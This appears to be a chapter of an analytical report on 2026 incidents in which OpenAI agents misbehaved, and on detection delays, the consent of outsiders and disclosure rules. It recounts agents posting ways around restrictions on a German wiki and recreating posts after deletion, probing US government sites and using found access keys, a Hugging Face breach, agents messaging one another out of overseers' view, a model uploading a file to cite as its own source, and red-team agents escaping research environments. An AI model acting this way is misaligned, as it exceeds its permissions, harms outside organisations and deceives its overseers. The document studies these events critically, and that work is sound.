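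Outsiders also had to deal with agents that hadn't broken into any systems. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents used it to share answers and ways of getting past restrictions. When a moderator started deleting the posts, backup pages appeared. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents were working on evaluation tasks.

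On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that agents searching American government websites over the summer had also gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one case in which agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. In another, agents found access keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. The evaluation organisation Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

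Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of those organisations may have suffered little harm.

### How long it took to notice

The table shows how long it took OpenAI, and then the public, to learn of five incidents in training or testing.

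| Incident | Setting | Start | When OpenAI noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leaving one another messages inside OpenAI | Training, then testing | 12 May | One team in late May, security leaders in July | 5 August |
| Hugging Face breach | Testing | 11 July | 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Posts on the German wiki | Testing | 24 May | Probably by 21 June | 4 September from researchers, 5 September from OpenAI |
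| File uploaded so that a model could cite it | Testing | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September |
| Agent questioning an outside chatbot | Training | September | Within 15 minutes | Late September |

According to SiliconANGLE, visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on the wiki on 21 June, four weeks after the first post, and the editing stopped the next day. (Nolan says the agents used the site for roughly two months.) OpenAI took another 76 days to acknowledge what had happened.

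The file upload, in which a model put a file on the internet so that it could cite it as a source, seems to have gone unnoticed longest. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the event to October 2025, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates the discovery of what appears to be the same case to 25 May 2026. The upload may have done little harm, but a developer that takes seven months to find a small breach of permission could take as long to find a larger one.

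At 10 units of damage a day, the nine days between the start of the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's discovery of its role would add up to 90 units, and the four weeks on the wiki would add up to 280. The daily damage on the wiki was surely much lower, so these figures show only how much the delay matters at a given rate of damage.

Detecting a problem also does little good until somebody stops the agents. In the September incident, OpenAI's staff had an alert within 15 minutes but took two and a half hours to stop the experiment, according to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*. At a loss of 10 a day, a delay that long means losing about 1. OpenAI has since built Control Room, which it says can cut off an experiment within 35 seconds, although no independent body has published a check of that claim.

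### Pauses after the incidents

After the July breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also stopped research in which its most advanced models could run code or use the internet. TechSpot reported in August that some of this work had resumed under tighter controls. OpenAI said the response had come at significant cost and had delayed its research.

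OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes that pause to the breach and to early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI might have slowed down because of that evidence alone, so only part of the lost time can be blamed on learning late about misalignment.

The September pause lasted 11 days, and training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses. It says the agents found no easy way to reach the internet without being detected by its monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood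 reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, so the repairs may not have covered everything.

OpenAI could have run the same exercise in the spring, when it would have interrupted less. Condon reports that the company expects to pause again as new problems emerge. That makes the worked example's figure of 2 for delay look low for a developer that learns from incidents, since it covers the pilot but not any pause the pilot might cause. But a pause does put some of the burden on the company that caused it, whereas Hugging Face and the wiki's moderator had no choice about their share.

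### People who never agreed to the risk

Staff know they are using an untried model, and partners usually sign an agreement, but the organisations in these incidents had not agreed to anything. Critics can fairly object that the developer gets the knowledge, and later the revenue, while outsiders bear part of the risk.

A developer that ignores those strangers will also choose its trials badly. In the worked example, the pilot is better than the test as long as it causes no more than 380 in harm. If the developer bears only half of that harm and counts everything else in full, the pilot will look better to it up to 760. But above 665, the pilot is worse for everyone combined than releasing the model with no further evidence.

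The philosopher Ibo van de Poel offers a way to judge such trials in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He argues that introducing a new technology is in effect an experiment on society, because nobody can foresee all its effects. He adapts the ethical principles for medical experiments on people into 16 conditions. Among them, there should be no other reasonable way to get the knowledge, and the experimenters should contain the risks, monitor the results, expand deliberately and be willing to stop. The people exposed should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. The hazards and benefits should be distributed fairly, and any harm should be reversible or compensated.

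A closely watched pilot can meet most of the conditions about learning. The first is a useful test for developers, who have no good reason to expose users to a new model if replaying old conversations would answer the question. OpenAI's July evaluation did badly on both sets of conditions, because the monitors were off and the outsiders could not know about the experiment or leave it. The Record noted that the breach was likely to raise questions about liability, which would affect whether anyone receives compensation.

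Requiring individual consent for every trial is too strict. One person could block a test that might help millions, and a developer cannot list in advance all the strangers an agent might reach. Societies allow people to drive past pedestrians who never consented, but they also require licences, speed limits and insurance. Van de Poel's list includes approval by democratically legitimate bodies, which could serve a similar purpose for AI trials.

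Consent also affects what developers can learn from a pilot. People who volunteer for a risky trial may keep better backups and watch the model more closely than later users will. A developer that accepts only well-informed volunteers treats people more fairly but gets less representative results.

Defenders of early trials reply that delay also harms people. If a sound model would help doctors spot dangerous drug combinations, some patients will suffer during every month of waiting, and they did not consent to that either. This argument is strongest when the people at risk would also benefit, such as patients at a hospital that tries the model. It does not justify the July breach. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible, so no users were waiting for it, and the company already had monitors it could have switched on.

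Many people also think a company has a stronger duty to avoid harming strangers than to help them. They have reason to prefer a separate limit on expected harm to outsiders, like the loss limit in Srivastava's framework. Developers would then design trials to stay within that limit, for example by denying the model internet access or working only with partners whose systems are isolated from outside systems.

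### Who receives the evidence

Evidence from a trial helps only if it reaches the people who need to act on it. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access. When this activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders of the security response did not know that the agents were communicating or what that meant. They fixed the faults they knew about, and the evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs like these.

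Other companies had no chance to learn from the wiki. OpenAI's visitors reached the site 20 days before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not announce what they had found. It later said it had treated misalignment mostly as a research question, to report in publications such as system cards. Nolan cites a Reuters report in which unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after the fact, according to The Indian Express.

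On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with reports on six incidents. Under the procedure described in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that may require warning outsiders, have no fixed deadline. OpenAI is now willing to publish before it has fully corrected the behaviour, which should make the reports more useful to other developers with similar models.

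The framework is weakest for the most serious cases. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slow track. In practice, OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it, but by then Hugging Face had already made the attack public. The framework is also voluntary, and ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that OpenAI's technical staff decide what to publish. OpenAI warns that the reports do not show how often misalignment occurs, so an outsider could use them to design a new test but not to estimate a failure rate.

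No American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Nolan. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators within 15 days, and the most serious within two days. The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report on the wiki but would not give the date. OpenAI had argued that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed a European code of practice that sets its own deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But reports under those rules go to regulators, so other developers may still learn nothing.

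Reports also need enough detail for readers to work out the cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports and usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. Without that reasoning, another developer may guard against the wrong fault. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep records of what the agent did, documentation of the system and information about its tools, and to give these to investigators on request.

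Outside investigators depend on OpenAI for this material. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, for the week around the breach. But OpenAI's terms excluded the later part of the attack on its own infrastructure and allowed only a few days at its offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups also need to maintain a good relationship with the company if they want access again.

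In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire, to work inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Apollo will have six people there for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.
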